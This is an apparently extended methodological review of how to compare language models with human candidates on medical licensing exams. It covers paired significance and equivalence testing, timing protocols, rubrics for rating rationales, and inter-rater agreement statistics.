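McNemar's test is the standard paired test for comparing the right and wrong answers of two test-takers on the same questions. It uses only the questions that one got right and the other got wrong. If the two are equally good, each should have got about half of those questions right.

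In the Turkish study, ChatGPT-4o got 54 questions right on all three runs and DeepSeek R1 got 46. The published P value of .021 matches a split of nine questions that only ChatGPT got right every time and one that only DeepSeek did. Ten fair coin tosses give a split at least that uneven about 2% of the time. An ordinary chi-squared test on the same totals, which ignores the fact that both models answered the same questions, gives a P value of about .05.

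That result is still weaker than it looks. Four models make six pairs, and with that many comparisons, one is more likely to reach P = .021 by chance. A joint test of all four models gave P = .065, and multiplying .021 by six to correct for the number of pairs gives about .13.

The Spanish comparison of GPT-4o, OpenAI's o1 and a panel of exam teachers shows why papers should report these splits. Benito and colleagues say they used chi-squared and Fisher tests, which ignore the pairing. However, their P values for the three pairs (.22, .07 and .75) match those from exact McNemar tests on splits of 5–1, 7–1 and 6–4, so they apparently ran the right test but misreported it. Readers could have checked this if the paper had published the splits.

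McNemar's test suits a model and one doctor, or a model and a panel with one agreed set of answers. For thousands of candidates, the best method depends on the data:

- If the exam authority releases only the share of candidates who got each question right, researchers can subtract that share from the model's result (1 or 0) on each question. They then average the differences and calculate the standard error from how much they vary.
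- If individual answers are available, a mixed model can use them all. It estimates the chance of a right answer from the ability of whoever is answering and the difficulty of the question, and it allows for the fact that both the people and the questions are samples.

Prem and colleagues used a mixed model to compare six language models on their 300 questions. Scores ranged from 85.7% to 91.7%, and the difference was not statistically significant (P = .07). *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) explains that mixed models can also handle linked questions, but that a simple one assumes that questions are equally similar within every group. This assumption could give misleading results if some vignettes contain near-duplicate questions and others do not.

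### Why "no significant difference" does not mean equal

A non-significant result can mean that two scores are close or that the study was too small to tell. In Prem and colleagues' comparison with physicians, the models led by 8.9 points on 90 questions (P = .08). That P value matches a 12–4 split in the models' favour on the questions that only one side answered correctly, which gives a 95% interval for their lead of roughly 0 to 17 points. The data are therefore about as compatible with a 17-point lead as with a tie.

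To show that two scores are practically equal, researchers need an equivalence test. They first choose a margin, the largest difference that they would still consider unimportant. They then calculate a 90% confidence interval for the paired difference and conclude that the scores are equivalent only if the whole interval lies within the margin. (The 90% interval corresponds to two one-sided tests at the 5% level, one for each end of the margin.)

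The margin should depend on what the result is for. A student choosing a revision aid may not care about a five-point difference, but an exam body that wants a model to check its answer key in place of a panel might find two points too many. Researchers should fix the margin before they see the results, since otherwise they can pick one that their interval fits. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) uses bounds fixed in advance and adds a useful check by comparing two samples from the same model to confirm that the method finds no difference.

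Whether the Spanish panel and o1 count as equivalent depends on the margin chosen. The panel got two more of the 176 questions right than o1 did after its follow-up prompt, a difference of 1.1 percentage points. They disagreed on ten questions, of which the panel got six right and o1 got four. This gives a 90% interval from about 1.8 points in o1's favour to 4.1 points in the panel's, so the two are equivalent with a margin of five points but not with a margin of three. This is only an illustration because nobody set a margin beforehand, and the interval is approximate because it is based on only ten disagreements.

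Showing that two test-takers perform equivalently can take hundreds of questions. If they are equally accurate and exactly one of them is right on 10% of questions, a study needs about 340 questions for an 80% chance of showing equivalence within five percentage points. For a margin of three points, it needs about 950, which is more than four complete Spanish exams.

### What is lost near 100%

As scores approach 100%, an exam becomes worse at separating the best models from each other and from expert panels. In the four Spanish exams of January 2026, all twelve combinations of model and setting had the same result on 678 of the 828 questions, so only the other 150 could distinguish between them.

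McNemar's test compares two models using only the questions that one got right and the other got wrong. A 5–0 split on those questions gives a P value of .06, and a 6–0 split gives .03, so a model with five or fewer errors cannot do significantly worse than another model, even one with a perfect score. On the 203 questions of the exam for doctors, five of the twelve combinations were in this range, with scores of 198 or more. Their order is mostly noise. With one of the two prompts, for example, GPT-5.2 got 199 questions right at low reasoning effort and 197 at medium effort.

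García-Hidalgo and colleagues acknowledge that the highest score in such a group is also likely to be partly luck. GPT-5.2 scored 202 out of 203, which gives a Wilson interval of 97.3% to 99.9%, so its true error rate could be from about one in 1,000 to one in 37. Ratios of error rates, such as the one in the German study of image questions, are very unstable for the same reason.

None of this affects the comparison with the average candidate, but it does matter for the comparison with the academy's teachers, who made six errors to GPT-5.2's one. If the teachers also missed the question that GPT-5.2 got wrong, then GPT-5.2 alone was right on five questions and the teachers alone on none (P = .06). If they got that question right, the split is 6–1 (P = .13). In either case, the difference on this exam is too small to show that GPT-5.2 is better than the teachers.

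## Measuring and comparing response time

A model can finish in seconds a test that takes a doctor several minutes, but researchers usually measure the two times in different ways. A model's time also depends heavily on settings and servers that have nothing to do with medicine, so speed is an unreliable way to choose between models with similar scores.

### How long candidates take

The exam's time limit is the weakest estimate of human response time because it doesn't reflect how long candidates actually take. In the Spanish exam that Benito and colleagues studied, the limit works out to 77 seconds per question, even for a candidate who leaves an hour early.

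Computer-based exams can record how long candidates actually take. For the BEA 2024 shared task, a competition on predicting question difficulty and response time, NBME released 667 retired USMLE questions with the average time candidates had spent on each. Yaneva, North and colleagues (2024) explain in *Findings from the First Shared Task on Automated Prediction of Difficulty* that NBME measured the time from when a question appeared on the screen until the candidate moved to the next one, plus the time spent on any later visits. At least about 300 candidates answered each question, all of them taking the exam for the first time to obtain a licence.

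*ITEC at BEA 2024 Shared Task* (Tack, Buseyne and colleagues, 2024) reproduces one of these questions. A 65-year-old woman's blood pressure stays high despite treatment, and a scan shows a narrowed kidney artery. Candidates took an average of 87.78 seconds to choose the most likely diagnosis.

Response times vary a lot from question to question. A program that predicted the same time for every question in the competition had a typical error of 31.7 seconds. The best entry reduced this to 23.9 seconds, so it explained about 43% of the variation in time. The best entry for predicting difficulty explained only about 8% of the variation in difficulty.

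Reading probably accounts for much of that gap. In *Item Difficulty and Response Time Prediction with Large Language Models*, Bulut, Gorgun and Tan (2024) point out that reading time is likely to depend on a question's wording, which the programs could analyse. Xiong and colleagues report a median question text length of 696 characters, or roughly 110 words. At an ordinary reading speed of 240 words a minute, a candidate needs nearly half a minute to read that before looking at the options.

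The recorded time also includes rechecking and depends on how candidates pace themselves. Candidates sit the exam in blocks of 45 to 60 minutes, so someone who finishes five minutes early may return to a doubtful answer, and someone running out of time may guess. With a different time limit, candidates would probably have spent different amounts of time on the same questions.

NBME released only the average response time for each question, so the data do not show how much candidates differed or whether those who answered correctly were faster. The averages are still a far better measure of how long candidates take than a time limit. NBME supplies the questions on request, so researchers could time a model on the same ones, except for the 70 whose images are missing from the dataset.

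### What a model's latency includes

A model's latency has five main parts:

- **Network:** the request travels to the provider's servers and the reply travels back.
- **Queue:** the request may wait until a machine is free.
- **Reading:** the model processes the question, usually quickly because it can handle many tokens at once.
- **Reasoning:** a reasoning model generates its working one token after another.
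- **Writing:** it generates the visible answer in the same way.

Reasoning and writing are usually the slowest parts of a model's response. *Large Language Models and their Awareness of Mechanics and Spatial Geometry* (2026), which tested models on engineering tasks, found that response time was almost proportional to the number of tokens generated. Switching on reasoning made some models more than ten times slower.

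The number of tokens a model generates depends partly on its effort setting. *Exstill* (2026), a paper about a processor for language models, cites results for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash at effort settings of 25 and 100. At the higher setting, the model generated about 2.5 times as many tokens, and its average score on eight reasoning tests rose from 67.1% to 76.3%.

The following example uses invented numbers to show how much these choices can affect response time. A model receives a 500-token question and generates 100 tokens a second. It uses 200 reasoning tokens at low effort and 2,000 at high effort. A bare answer takes 10 tokens, and an explanation adds 300. During busy hours, the queue is longer and the servers run at half speed.

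| Invented scenario (times in seconds) | Network | Queue | Reading | Reasoning | Writing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low effort, letter only | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 2.0 | 0.1 | 2.7 |
| High effort, letter only | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 20.0 | 0.1 | 20.7 |
| High effort, with explanation | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 20.0 | 3.1 | 23.7 |
| High effort, with explanation, busy hour | 0.2 | 5.0 | 0.2 | 40.0 | 6.2 | 51.6 |

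If a candidate takes 80 seconds to answer the same question, the model is about 30 times as fast in the top row and about one and a half times as fast in the bottom row. Better hardware would also shorten the model's times without changing the model or its answers.

Sending questions in parallel also makes response times harder to interpret. At 20.7 seconds each, 200 questions take 69 minutes one after another. If the researchers send 50 at a time and the servers don't slow down, the whole exam takes about 83 seconds, or 0.4 seconds per question. That figure reflects throughput, the amount of work done in a given time. A user would still wait 20.7 seconds for an answer.

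### Two comparisons with people

*Potential of large language models for rapid clinical information support* (Russ, Bedenbender and colleagues, 2026) describes a 15-question quiz about sudden kidney injury, held at a German medical congress. The 123 doctors and students who completed it took an average of 7.3 minutes, while ChatGPT took about half a minute. ChatGPT was probably much faster than most of the participants, but the ratio of about 15 to 1 is only a rough estimate.

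The human response time covers the whole questionnaire, including questions about gender, career stage and specialty. The station was unstaffed, so participants could have chatted with colleagues or looked things up. ChatGPT received both patient cases and all the questions in a single prompt, and each model took the main test only once.

Russ and colleagues tested 13 models but gave a response time, half a minute, only for "ChatGPT", as an example. Six of the 13 were versions of ChatGPT, with scores from 73% to 100%, so readers can't tell how accurate the timed version was. The human participants averaged 49% and spent only about 29 seconds per question, a third of the time that licensing candidates spent on the question about the kidney artery. The questions were different, and people at a congress stand also have little reason to take their time.

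In *Initial-Visit Specialty Triage in Rare Diseases Using Large Language Models*, Song, Xu and colleagues (2026) timed three nurses, three people without medical training and 14 models on a triage task rather than an exam. For each of 78 published cases, they had to decide which medical specialty should first see a patient who turned out to have a rare disease.

| Who answered | Average time per case | Accuracy |
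|---|---|---|
| Nurses | 42.5 seconds | 49.1% |
| People without medical training | 30.9 seconds | 45.7% |
| Models | 30.0 seconds | 59.8% |

The models' average of about 30 seconds is a poor description of most of the models tested. Their times ranged from 2.97 seconds for Llama 3.1 8B to 154.25 seconds for a reasoning version of Qwen3, and leaving out that Qwen3 model would lower the average to about 20.5 seconds. Of the 14 models, 11 were faster than the average nurse. The overall difference between models and nurses was not statistically significant, with a 95% confidence interval from 28 seconds in the models' favour to 10 seconds in the nurses'.

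Song and colleagues divided each person's total session time by the number of cases, so any pauses between cases counted, but they timed each model request separately. They rightly describe the comparison as exploratory because of this difference and because network conditions and server load may have affected the models' times.

### Does taking longer improve accuracy?

In *Quantifying the speed-accuracy trade-off of large language models*, Nguyen, Ha and colleagues (2025) compared faster and slower systems from three companies on 1,766 oral-surgery questions. They told the models not to explain their answers, so that long explanations would not distort the response times.

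| Company | Faster system | Slower system | Gain in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4o: 0.2 s, 81.4% | o3: 2.1 s, 87.3% | 5.9 points |
| Microsoft | Copilot Quick: 0.2 s, 77.9% | Copilot Deep: 3.0 s, 81.7% | 3.8 points |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Flash: 0.1 s, 82.1% | Gemini 2.5 Pro: 3.1 s, 88.3% | 6.2 points |

The slower system was more accurate in every pair, but the systems differ in more than their reasoning time. The times are surprisingly short. Nguyen and colleagues sent the questions in batches of ten and timed each batch, so the median times in the table are probably a tenth of the time a user would have waited. If so, Gemini 2.5 Pro typically took about 31 seconds to return ten answers.

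They also report that the three slower systems took about half a second longer on questions they got wrong. If every question in a batch received the same time, this only shows that slower batches contained more errors. The published ranges fit that explanation. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, times range from 0.2 to 12.6 seconds for both right and wrong answers. If times were assigned by batch, the statistical test would have treated about 177 separate timings as 1,766.

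In other studies the slower model was less accurate. *Comparing ChatGPT and DeepSeek for Assessment of Multiple-Choice Questions* (Anusitviwat, Suwannaphisit and colleagues, 2025) tested both models on 209 orthopaedic questions written for Thai medical students. ChatGPT averaged 10.4 seconds and got 80.4% right, while DeepSeek averaged 34.4 seconds and got 74.2% right. The paper does not define when timing started and stopped, and some of the difference in time may come from how busy the companies' servers were.

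In the rare-disease study, the reasoning version of the larger Qwen3 model took four times as long as the ordinary version across all the cases and was about three points less accurate. Extra reasoning can help with a problem that needs several steps, but it is less likely to help if the model doesn't know the relevant fact.

### When the mean and the median disagree

ChatGPT's response times on the orthopaedic questions had a mean of 10.4 seconds and a standard deviation of 13.3 seconds. Since no time can be below zero, most answers must have been fairly quick and a few very slow. When times are this skewed, comparing means can lead to a different conclusion than comparing medians.

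Akbari Neisiyani and Taghizad (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Models on Iranian Doctoral Entrance Exams*, gave four models 433 engineering exam questions in both Persian and English. They timed each answer from submission of the question until the complete reply arrived.

| Model | Median | Mean | Median, text questions | Median, questions with figures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | **32.0 s** | 76.0 s | **17.4 s** | 133.6 s |
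| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 38.4 s | 62.8 s | 25.9 s | 72.9 s |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 45.3 s | **57.6 s** | 41.0 s | **66.5 s** |
| GPT-5 | 57.8 s | 77.5 s | 41.2 s | 98.1 s |

Grok had the shortest median response time and Claude the shortest mean. Grok answered most text questions quickly but was very slow on many with figures, and its slowest reply took 508 seconds. A student asking one typical question would get an answer sooner from Grok, but running all 433 questions one after another would take about 6.9 hours with Claude and 9.1 with Grok.

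All four models had longer median times for wrong answers than for right ones. Questions with figures may explain part of this gap, because every model was slower and less accurate on them. The times also include any web searches and delays on Perplexity, the website through which the researchers used the models, so they don't show how fast each model would run elsewhere.

### Waiting time, computing cost and mental effort

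Exams normally give no marks for finishing early, so speed doesn't make a model a better candidate, though it may make the model more useful in practice. A doctor who asks a question during a consultation will care whether the answer takes three seconds or three minutes. But the doctor also has to check the answer, and a 300-token explanation (about 225 words) takes nearly a minute to read. Cutting the model's response time from 20 seconds to 10 would therefore save little of the doctor's total time.

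Waiting time is also a poor guide to computing cost. In the invented example, the wait more than doubles during the busy hour, but the model generates the same number of tokens, so the bill would normally be the same. *Exstill* notes that OpenAI, for example, charges for reasoning tokens as output. These tokens therefore add to the bill even when the user sees only one letter.

*Reasoning Models Can Be Effective Without Thinking* (2025) shows that a method can reduce response time more than it reduces the number of tokens generated. On one set of mathematical proofs, it compared a single long attempt with many short attempts made in parallel. The short attempts were slightly more accurate, and they cut waiting time by a factor of 6.5 and tokens by a factor of 3.9. The method needs a program that can check proofs, and no similar program exists for most medical questions.

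Neither seconds nor tokens directly measure mental effort. A candidate may spend 90 seconds on an easy question because it is long, and a model's response time could double because the server is slow. Server speed does not affect token counts, and researchers have tested whether these counts rise on the same problems that take people longer.

In *The cost of thinking is similar between large reasoning models and humans*, de Varda and colleagues (2025) found that the length of a model's reasoning predicted human response times. This held both within each type of task and across types, so the kinds of problem that took people longer also led to longer reasoning in models. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) reports that the earlier study covered seven tasks, with DeepSeek-R1 as the main model and similar results for five others. The 2026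 paper studies abductive reasoning, which means finding the best explanation for the evidence and is close to what a doctor does when making a diagnosis.

This is good evidence that some of the same problems are demanding for both people and reasoning models. *Humans and AI respond similarly to task difficulty* (2025) acknowledges that it does not show that both solve them in the same way. The reasoning text also may not accurately record the model's computation. According to the McGovern Institute at MIT, where the original research took place, the researchers note that the text often contains errors or nonsense even when the final answer is right. They maintain that the match in effort still needs explaining, whatever the text means.

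*Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (2026) suggests that people disengage from difficult questions while reasoning models keep going. A short human response time can therefore mean that the question was easy or that the person gave up. NBME's average times include both cases.

Changing the effort setting apparently makes little difference to how closely token counts follow human response times. *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (2026) found no change, and it describes token counts as only a coarse measure of computation.

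The correlation between a model's token counts and human response times has no units, which is its most important limitation for comparing speed. If the model became ten times faster, the correlation would not change. It therefore can't be used to convert 1,000 tokens into human seconds, or to show that a model that answers in three seconds made less effort than a doctor who took 80.

Medical exams also depend heavily on reading and remembered facts, so the match may be weaker there. NBME's text questions would allow a direct test, as long as the researchers adjusted for question length. Otherwise, they might find only that long questions take people longer to read and give models more to write about.

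### A protocol for timing

1. Give people and models the same questions and require the same output. If people only choose an option, the model should do the same. Researchers who also want explanations should collect them from both sides and time them separately.
2. Send one question per request. If speed in bulk is of interest, report it separately, with the number of questions per request and the number of requests running at once.
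3. State the start and stop points. For people, NBME's definition works well. For a model, start when the software sends the question and stop when the complete reply arrives. If the reply includes an explanation, also record when the chosen option appears.
4. Let software keep the time. Nagamori, Kosai and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of GPT-based large language generative AI models as study aids*, timed older models by hand with a stopwatch. That was good enough to separate averages of 14 and 71 seconds, but it would not be for differences of a tenth of a second.
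5. Repeat the test at different hours and on different days, and publish the dates, the service used and the effort setting. For a model on the researchers' own computers, name the hardware. Decide beforehand how to count failed requests, and include the time spent on retries.
6. Report the median, the interquartile range (the middle half of the times), the mean and the longest time. Give separate figures for questions with images. If the exam authority supplies only human means, compare them with the model's means on the same questions.
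7. Put accuracy beside time for every person, model and setting. A program that always answers "A" would be the fastest of all.
8. Report cost separately, with the numbers of input, reasoning and answer tokens and the price on the day of the test.
9. Describe the result as a wait through a particular service: "users of this service waited a median of 12 seconds" is a claim the data can support, and "the model thinks faster than doctors" is not.

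## Rating explanations for coherence, correctness and harm

Researchers who rate a model's explanations often ask for a single score, labelled "coherence" or "quality". That score can mix four separate questions:

- Does the rationale support the chosen option without contradicting itself?
- Is its medicine correct?
- Could it harm a patient if someone acted on it?
- Is it faithful to what actually produced the answer?

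An invented item shows how the answers can differ. A 30-year-old man develops hives, wheezing and a blood pressure of 80/50 a few minutes after eating peanuts. The candidate must choose which drug to give first: adrenaline, an antihistamine, a steroid or an antibiotic. A model correctly chooses adrenaline and explains that this is anaphylaxis, that adrenaline raises the blood pressure and opens the airways, and that the doctor should inject 5 mg into the thigh.

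| Question | Verdict on the rationale |
|---|---|
| Does it support the option? | Yes, every statement points to adrenaline |
| Is the medicine correct? | Only partly, because the usual adult dose is 0.5 mg |
| Could it harm a patient? | Yes, through a tenfold overdose |
| Is it faithful? | The text alone cannot show this |

If the prompt included a remark that a senior doctor favoured adrenaline, and the model chose the steroid when the researchers left it out, the rationale would be unfaithful because it omits the remark that decided the answer.

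Correctness and harm also need separate scores. A wrong date for the discovery of adrenaline would harm nobody, but a rationale with no false statements could be dangerous if it implied that a patient with anaphylaxis could go straight home, since the reaction sometimes returns after it settles.

### Accuracy, concordance and insight

When Kung and colleagues tested ChatGPT on American licensing questions, two physicians scored each reply for accuracy, concordance and insight. Concordance is roughly coherence, or whether the explanation matches the answer. An insight is a statement that a typical candidate, such as a second-year student for Step 1, would find new, not obvious and valid. The physicians worked separately and scored all the items for accuracy, then concordance, then insight. A third physician settled 21 items on which they could not agree.

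Answers and explanations matched in 94.6% of replies. When the prompt told ChatGPT to justify its choice and reject the other options, they matched for 99.1% of right answers and 85.1% of wrong ones. A matching explanation is therefore little evidence that the answer is right. The raters had already marked every answer right or wrong, so they may have read the explanations of wrong answers more critically, which could explain part of the gap.

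ChatGPT offered at least one insight in 88.9% of replies, but Kung and colleagues describe no deduction for false or dangerous statements. The adrenaline rationale would pass on accuracy and concordance and might earn a point for insight, and the overdose in it would not lower its score.

Yiu and Lam (2023), in *Performance of large language models at the MRCS Part A*, applied the same scheme to 300 practice questions for the exam that British doctors must pass before higher surgical training. They tested ChatGPT, running on GPT-4, and Google's Bard. For wrong answers, 66.7% of ChatGPT's explanations and 49.2% of Bard's matched the chosen option. ChatGPT answered every question twice, and about 60 of its 600 replies combined a wrong answer with an explanation that supported it. These replies are the worst for a student because they contain no sign of the error, so it is hard to see a higher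 concordance score on wrong answers as a merit.

Some of the replies that Yiu and Lam quote show details of the models' errors that the scores don't capture. One question concerned a patient whose high calcium was affecting the heart tracing. Bard chose zoledronic acid, a drug that takes days to work, and wrote that saline "will not lower the calcium level". This explanation supports its choice, but saline is the correct first treatment. In another reply, Bard placed a bicarbonate level of 32 within a normal range of 22 to 26, a mistake that anyone can spot without medical training. Both models also followed an outdated guideline on where to insert a needle for a collapsed lung, which only a rater who knew the current guideline would notice.

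### R-IDEA, a scale for doctors' written reasoning

R-IDEA is a ten-point scale that medical teachers developed to assess trainee doctors' admission notes. It covers the summary of the case, the list of possible diagnoses, the reasons for the leading one and the reasons for the alternatives. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo, 2026) reports an intraclass correlation of 0.84 between raters, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The correlation for an earlier version of the scale was 0.53 to 0.64.

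*Clinical Reasoning of a Generative Artificial Intelligence Model Compared With Physicians* (2024) used R-IDEA to score both doctors and GPT-4. Each of 21 attending physicians (fully qualified hospital doctors) and 18 residents worked through one of 20 cases in four stages and wrote out their reasoning. GPT-4 did all 20 with the same instructions. Mitchell (2024), in *Chatbot Outperformed Physicians in Clinical Reasoning in Head-To-Head Study*, gives median scores of 10 for GPT-4, 9 for the attending physicians and 8 for the residents. But GPT-4's answers also contained incorrect reasoning significantly more often than the residents'. GPT-4 could score higher despite these errors because R-IDEA measures how well someone documents their reasoning, and a complete, well-organised note can still contain false statements.

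Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2024), in *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, gave the same cases to o1-preview, an early reasoning model from OpenAI. It got a perfect score on 78 of 80 responses, compared with 47 of 80 for GPT-4, 28 of 80 for attending physicians and 16 of 80 for residents. (The residents' figure should probably be 16 of 72, or 22% rather than 20%, because 18 residents with four stages each produce 72 responses.) The scores for GPT-4 and the doctors came from the earlier study, so the new raters marked only o1-preview's responses and presumably knew it. They may have been more generous or stricter than the earlier raters. With 78 perfect scores out of 80, the scale could also hardly show whether another model was better.

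The gap between people and models was narrower in *Clinical Reasoning and Knowledge Assessment of Rheumatology Residents Compared to AI Models*, where the human median was 7.0 and GPT-4's was 7.5.

R-IDEA suits open cases better than exam questions, because a multiple-choice question already lists the alternatives and a question about a drug dose has no diagnoses to rank.

### Rubrics for a single item

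An item-specific rubric lists what a good rationale for one question should and should not contain. For the anaphylaxis item, it might require the rationale to recognise anaphylaxis and cite the low blood pressure or the wheezing, and it might prohibit any dose above 0.5 mg. Raters answer yes or no to each criterion, so their judgements depend less on personal taste than they would with a five-point scale. In one experiment that Jiang and colleagues cite, splitting judgements into yes-or-no questions raised the average agreement between twelve models acting as raters by 0.45.

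MedThink-Bench, a recent test set, has 500 medical questions with experts' step-by-step solutions, and models earn credit for the expert steps that their rationales contain. HealthBench, another recent test set, covers health conversations and subtracts points for harmful content.

The criteria need weights because they are not equally important. In a 2026 study summarised by Jiang and colleagues, Ismail, Chen and Merali wrote 184 criteria for five difficult cases. Models met 80% to 90% of the simple, low-stakes criteria but only 32.4% to 41.7% of the most critical ones. An unweighted checklist would have hidden much of this difference. Jiang and colleagues recommend capping the score of any response that leaves out something essential for safety, so that minor points cannot make up for the omission.

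Raters who use only a checklist of required points will miss false statements that the checklist doesn't anticipate, so coverage and correctness need separate scores. Jiang and colleagues cite a test of long, expert-level documents in which models covered over two-thirds of the checklist items, but coverage was only weakly related to accuracy.

A simpler option is to give each property its own scale. Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, asked five physicians to rate 90 replies from three models to patients' questions. The physicians used scales from 1 to 5 for logical consistency, medical accuracy, completeness, appropriate urgency and potential harm, and their ratings differed clearly between the models. Ten people without medical training rated the same replies for trustworthiness, ease of understanding and how easily they could act on them, and gave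 all three models similar scores.

None of these instruments measures faithfulness, and each has other blind spots:

| Instrument | What it can detect | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, concordance and insight | An explanation that does not match the answer or adds nothing useful | False or dangerous statements beside good ones |
| R-IDEA | A missing summary, missing alternatives or missing reasons | False statements in a complete note |
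| Item-specific rubric | Omitted steps and the errors its authors expected | Unexpected errors, and sound reasoning by another route |
| Separate expert scales | Any error or danger that the raters recognise | Errors outside the raters' own knowledge |

### Getting explanations from people

Exam records lack human rationales, but researchers have several established ways to collect them. *Transformation and articulation of clinical data to understand students’ clinical reasoning* describes written case notes, essays that justify a diagnosis, and thinking aloud while working on a case.

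Short written justifications are easier to compare with a model's explanations than think-aloud transcripts, which capture people's reasons as they occur but also their hesitation and backtracking. Each participant can submit a final answer and then explain it, under the same instructions and word limit as the model. At 100 words per item, a 200-question exam would require 20,000 words from each person, so a random sample of perhaps 30 items is more realistic.

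Researchers should compare the models' explanations with the human candidates' separately for right and wrong answers. Otherwise, the group with more right answers will tend to get better ratings for its explanations even if it is no better at explaining.

Printed explanations from question banks are a poor substitute for candidates' own. Their writers knew the correct answers and had time to edit, so the explanations resemble a teacher's more than a candidate's. In some studies, including one of São Paulo's residency exam, researchers collect no human explanations and have physicians rate only the models'. Readers can use such ratings to rank the models, but not to conclude that a model explains its answers better than people do.

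### CaBot and the 16 correct guesses

One published source of human explanations is the case conferences that *The New England Journal of Medicine* has printed since 1923, in which an expert works through a difficult case in front of colleagues. Buckley, Conci and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching large language models to reason like expert diagnosticians*, built a system called Dr. CaBot to write such discussions. They showed five internal medicine doctors 31 pairs of discussions, one in each pair by CaBot and the other by the original physician, and asked which was which.

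The doctors identified the source correctly in 16 of 62 trials (26%), with one "unsure" counted as wrong. Random guessing would have produced about 31 correct answers, which suggests that the doctors noticed a difference between CaBot's discussions and the originals but misread it. One doctor, for example, found "human speech patterns" in CaBot's text and "AI speech patterns" in the physician's. Buckley and colleagues conclude instead that physicians were unable to distinguish the two. The two guesses in a pair were probably not independent, but the result would be below chance even with only 31 independent trials.

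The researchers intended this resemblance. For each case, they gave the system two published discussions of similar cases to imitate, and its instructions discouraged bullet points and concluding sections. They refined the system on nine other cases. They also excluded conferences in which the physician had known the diagnosis, treated the patient or shown figures or tables.

The doctors also scored 44 of the texts from 1 to 5 on overall quality, justification, citations and how engaging they were for learners. CaBot scored higher on all four. The mistaken guesses may have raised its scores, because doctors who trust human experts more could have rated CaBot's texts higher after taking them for human work. CaBot could also search a database of medical abstracts up to 25 times per case, which would have helped its citations. None of the four scales measured harm.

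### Hiding the source, the style and the key

Brodeur and colleagues blinded raters more thoroughly in another experiment, which used real emergency patients. They reduced every answer to a plain list of up to five diagnoses and spelled out the abbreviations. A doctor who compared 100 of the lists with the originals found one error. The two raters said they couldn't tell the source of about 84% of the lists. When they guessed, one was apparently right about nine times in ten and the other less than one time in five, so a few lists may still have revealed their source. This method removes the reasoning along with the style, so it can't be used for rating explanations.

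Researchers can set the same word limit for rationales from people and models, remove headings and bullet points, and correct spelling. If an editor also evens out the style, a second person should check that the medical content is unchanged. Raters should guess the source of each text, with "can't tell" as an option, so that readers can judge whether the blinding worked.

Length needs particular care when comparing explanations because a longer one has more room for insights and rubric points. It also has more room for errors, which some rating instruments ignore. Reporting the average word count for models and human candidates lets readers check whether the higher-scoring group also wrote longer explanations.

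Raters who have seen the answer key may score a weak argument for the right option too generously. Coherence can be scored without the key, so raters should score it first, using only the question, the chosen option and the rationale. They can then receive the key and a reference explanation before scoring correctness and harm. Without the key, a fluent argument for a wrong option might persuade raters who are unsure of the answer.

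### When 92% agreement gives a kappa of 0.29

Suppose two raters each judge 100 rationales as good or bad:

| | Rater B: good | Rater B: bad |
|---|---|---|
| **Rater A: good** | 90 | 4 |
| **Rater A: bad** | 4 | 2 |

They agree on 92 of the 100. Some of that agreement could be luck, so researchers usually report a coefficient that corrects for chance. Cohen's kappa and Gwet's AC1 have the same general form:

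$$\text{coefficient} = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement, 0.92, and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. The coefficients differ only in how they estimate $p_e$.

Kappa assumes that each rater hands out "good" and "bad" at random, at their own usual rates. If $p_A$ and $p_B$ are the shares that raters A and B call good, both 0.94 here, then:

$$p_e = p_A p_B + (1-p_A)(1-p_B) = 0.94^2 + 0.06^2 = 0.887$$

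$$\kappa = \frac{0.92 - 0.887}{1 - 0.887} = 0.29$$

AC1 assumes that raters guess only on cases they find hard, and that there are few such cases when nearly all ratings fall in one category. With $\pi$ as the average of $p_A$ and $p_B$:

$$p_e = 2\pi(1-\pi) = 2 \times 0.94 \times 0.06 = 0.113$$

$$\text{AC1} = \frac{0.92 - 0.113}{1 - 0.113} = 0.91$$

Kappa is low because two raters who each called 94% of rationales good at random would agree 88.7% of the time. The actual raters agreed 92% of the time, exceeding chance by 3.3 points out of a possible 11.3. If they had agreed that 46 of 100 rationales were good and 46 were bad, agreement would still have been 92%, but kappa and AC1 would both have been 0.84.

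For a rating of harm, the low kappa reflects a real problem, although many statisticians treat it as a paradox and prefer AC1 in such cases. Between them, the raters called ten rationales bad, but they agreed on only two of those. If "bad" means dangerous, an AC1 of 0.91 would hide that the raters mostly disagree about which explanations are dangerous.

It helps to report agreement separately for each category. For "good", agreement is twice the number of explanations both raters called good, divided by the total number of "good" ratings they gave, which gives 180 out of 188, or 96%. The same calculation for "bad" gives 4 out of 12, or 33%.

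The same problem occurs in real studies. When Brodeur and colleagues had two physicians rate o1-preview's choice of diagnostic tests, the physicians agreed on 113 of 132 cases (86%), but kappa was only 0.28 because nearly all the ratings were high. If both raters give every text the same single rating, calculating kappa requires dividing zero by zero, so *MedCaseAgent* (2026) lists it as undefined for one of its measures.

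A paper should therefore publish the full table of ratings, the raw agreement, the agreement for each category, and both coefficients with confidence intervals. In the worked example, so few of the 100 rationales are bad that the 95% interval for kappa runs from about −0.07 to 0.65, which is too wide to reveal much about how well the raters would agree on other rationales. A separate test of the raters with more bad rationales would show this more clearly.

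### Language models as raters

Expert ratings are slow and expensive, so many researchers now use a language model as the rater. It receives the question, the response and a reference answer or rubric, and returns a score.

Language models' ratings vary widely in how well they agree with clinicians' ratings. Lasik and colleagues compared how DeepSeek-V4-Pro and medical experts marked open-ended answers to Polish exam questions. They found a kappa of 0.649 after removing one expert whose ratings were out of line with the rest. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review of such studies, reports 0.88 agreement for GPT-4o on the quality of medical images but lower agreement on questions about mental health. It also describes a study with 80% raw agreement but a kappa of 0.59. An audit of 21 models, cited by Jiang and colleagues, found that raw agreement was 33 to 41 percentage points higher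 than kappa, so raw agreement alone is not enough.

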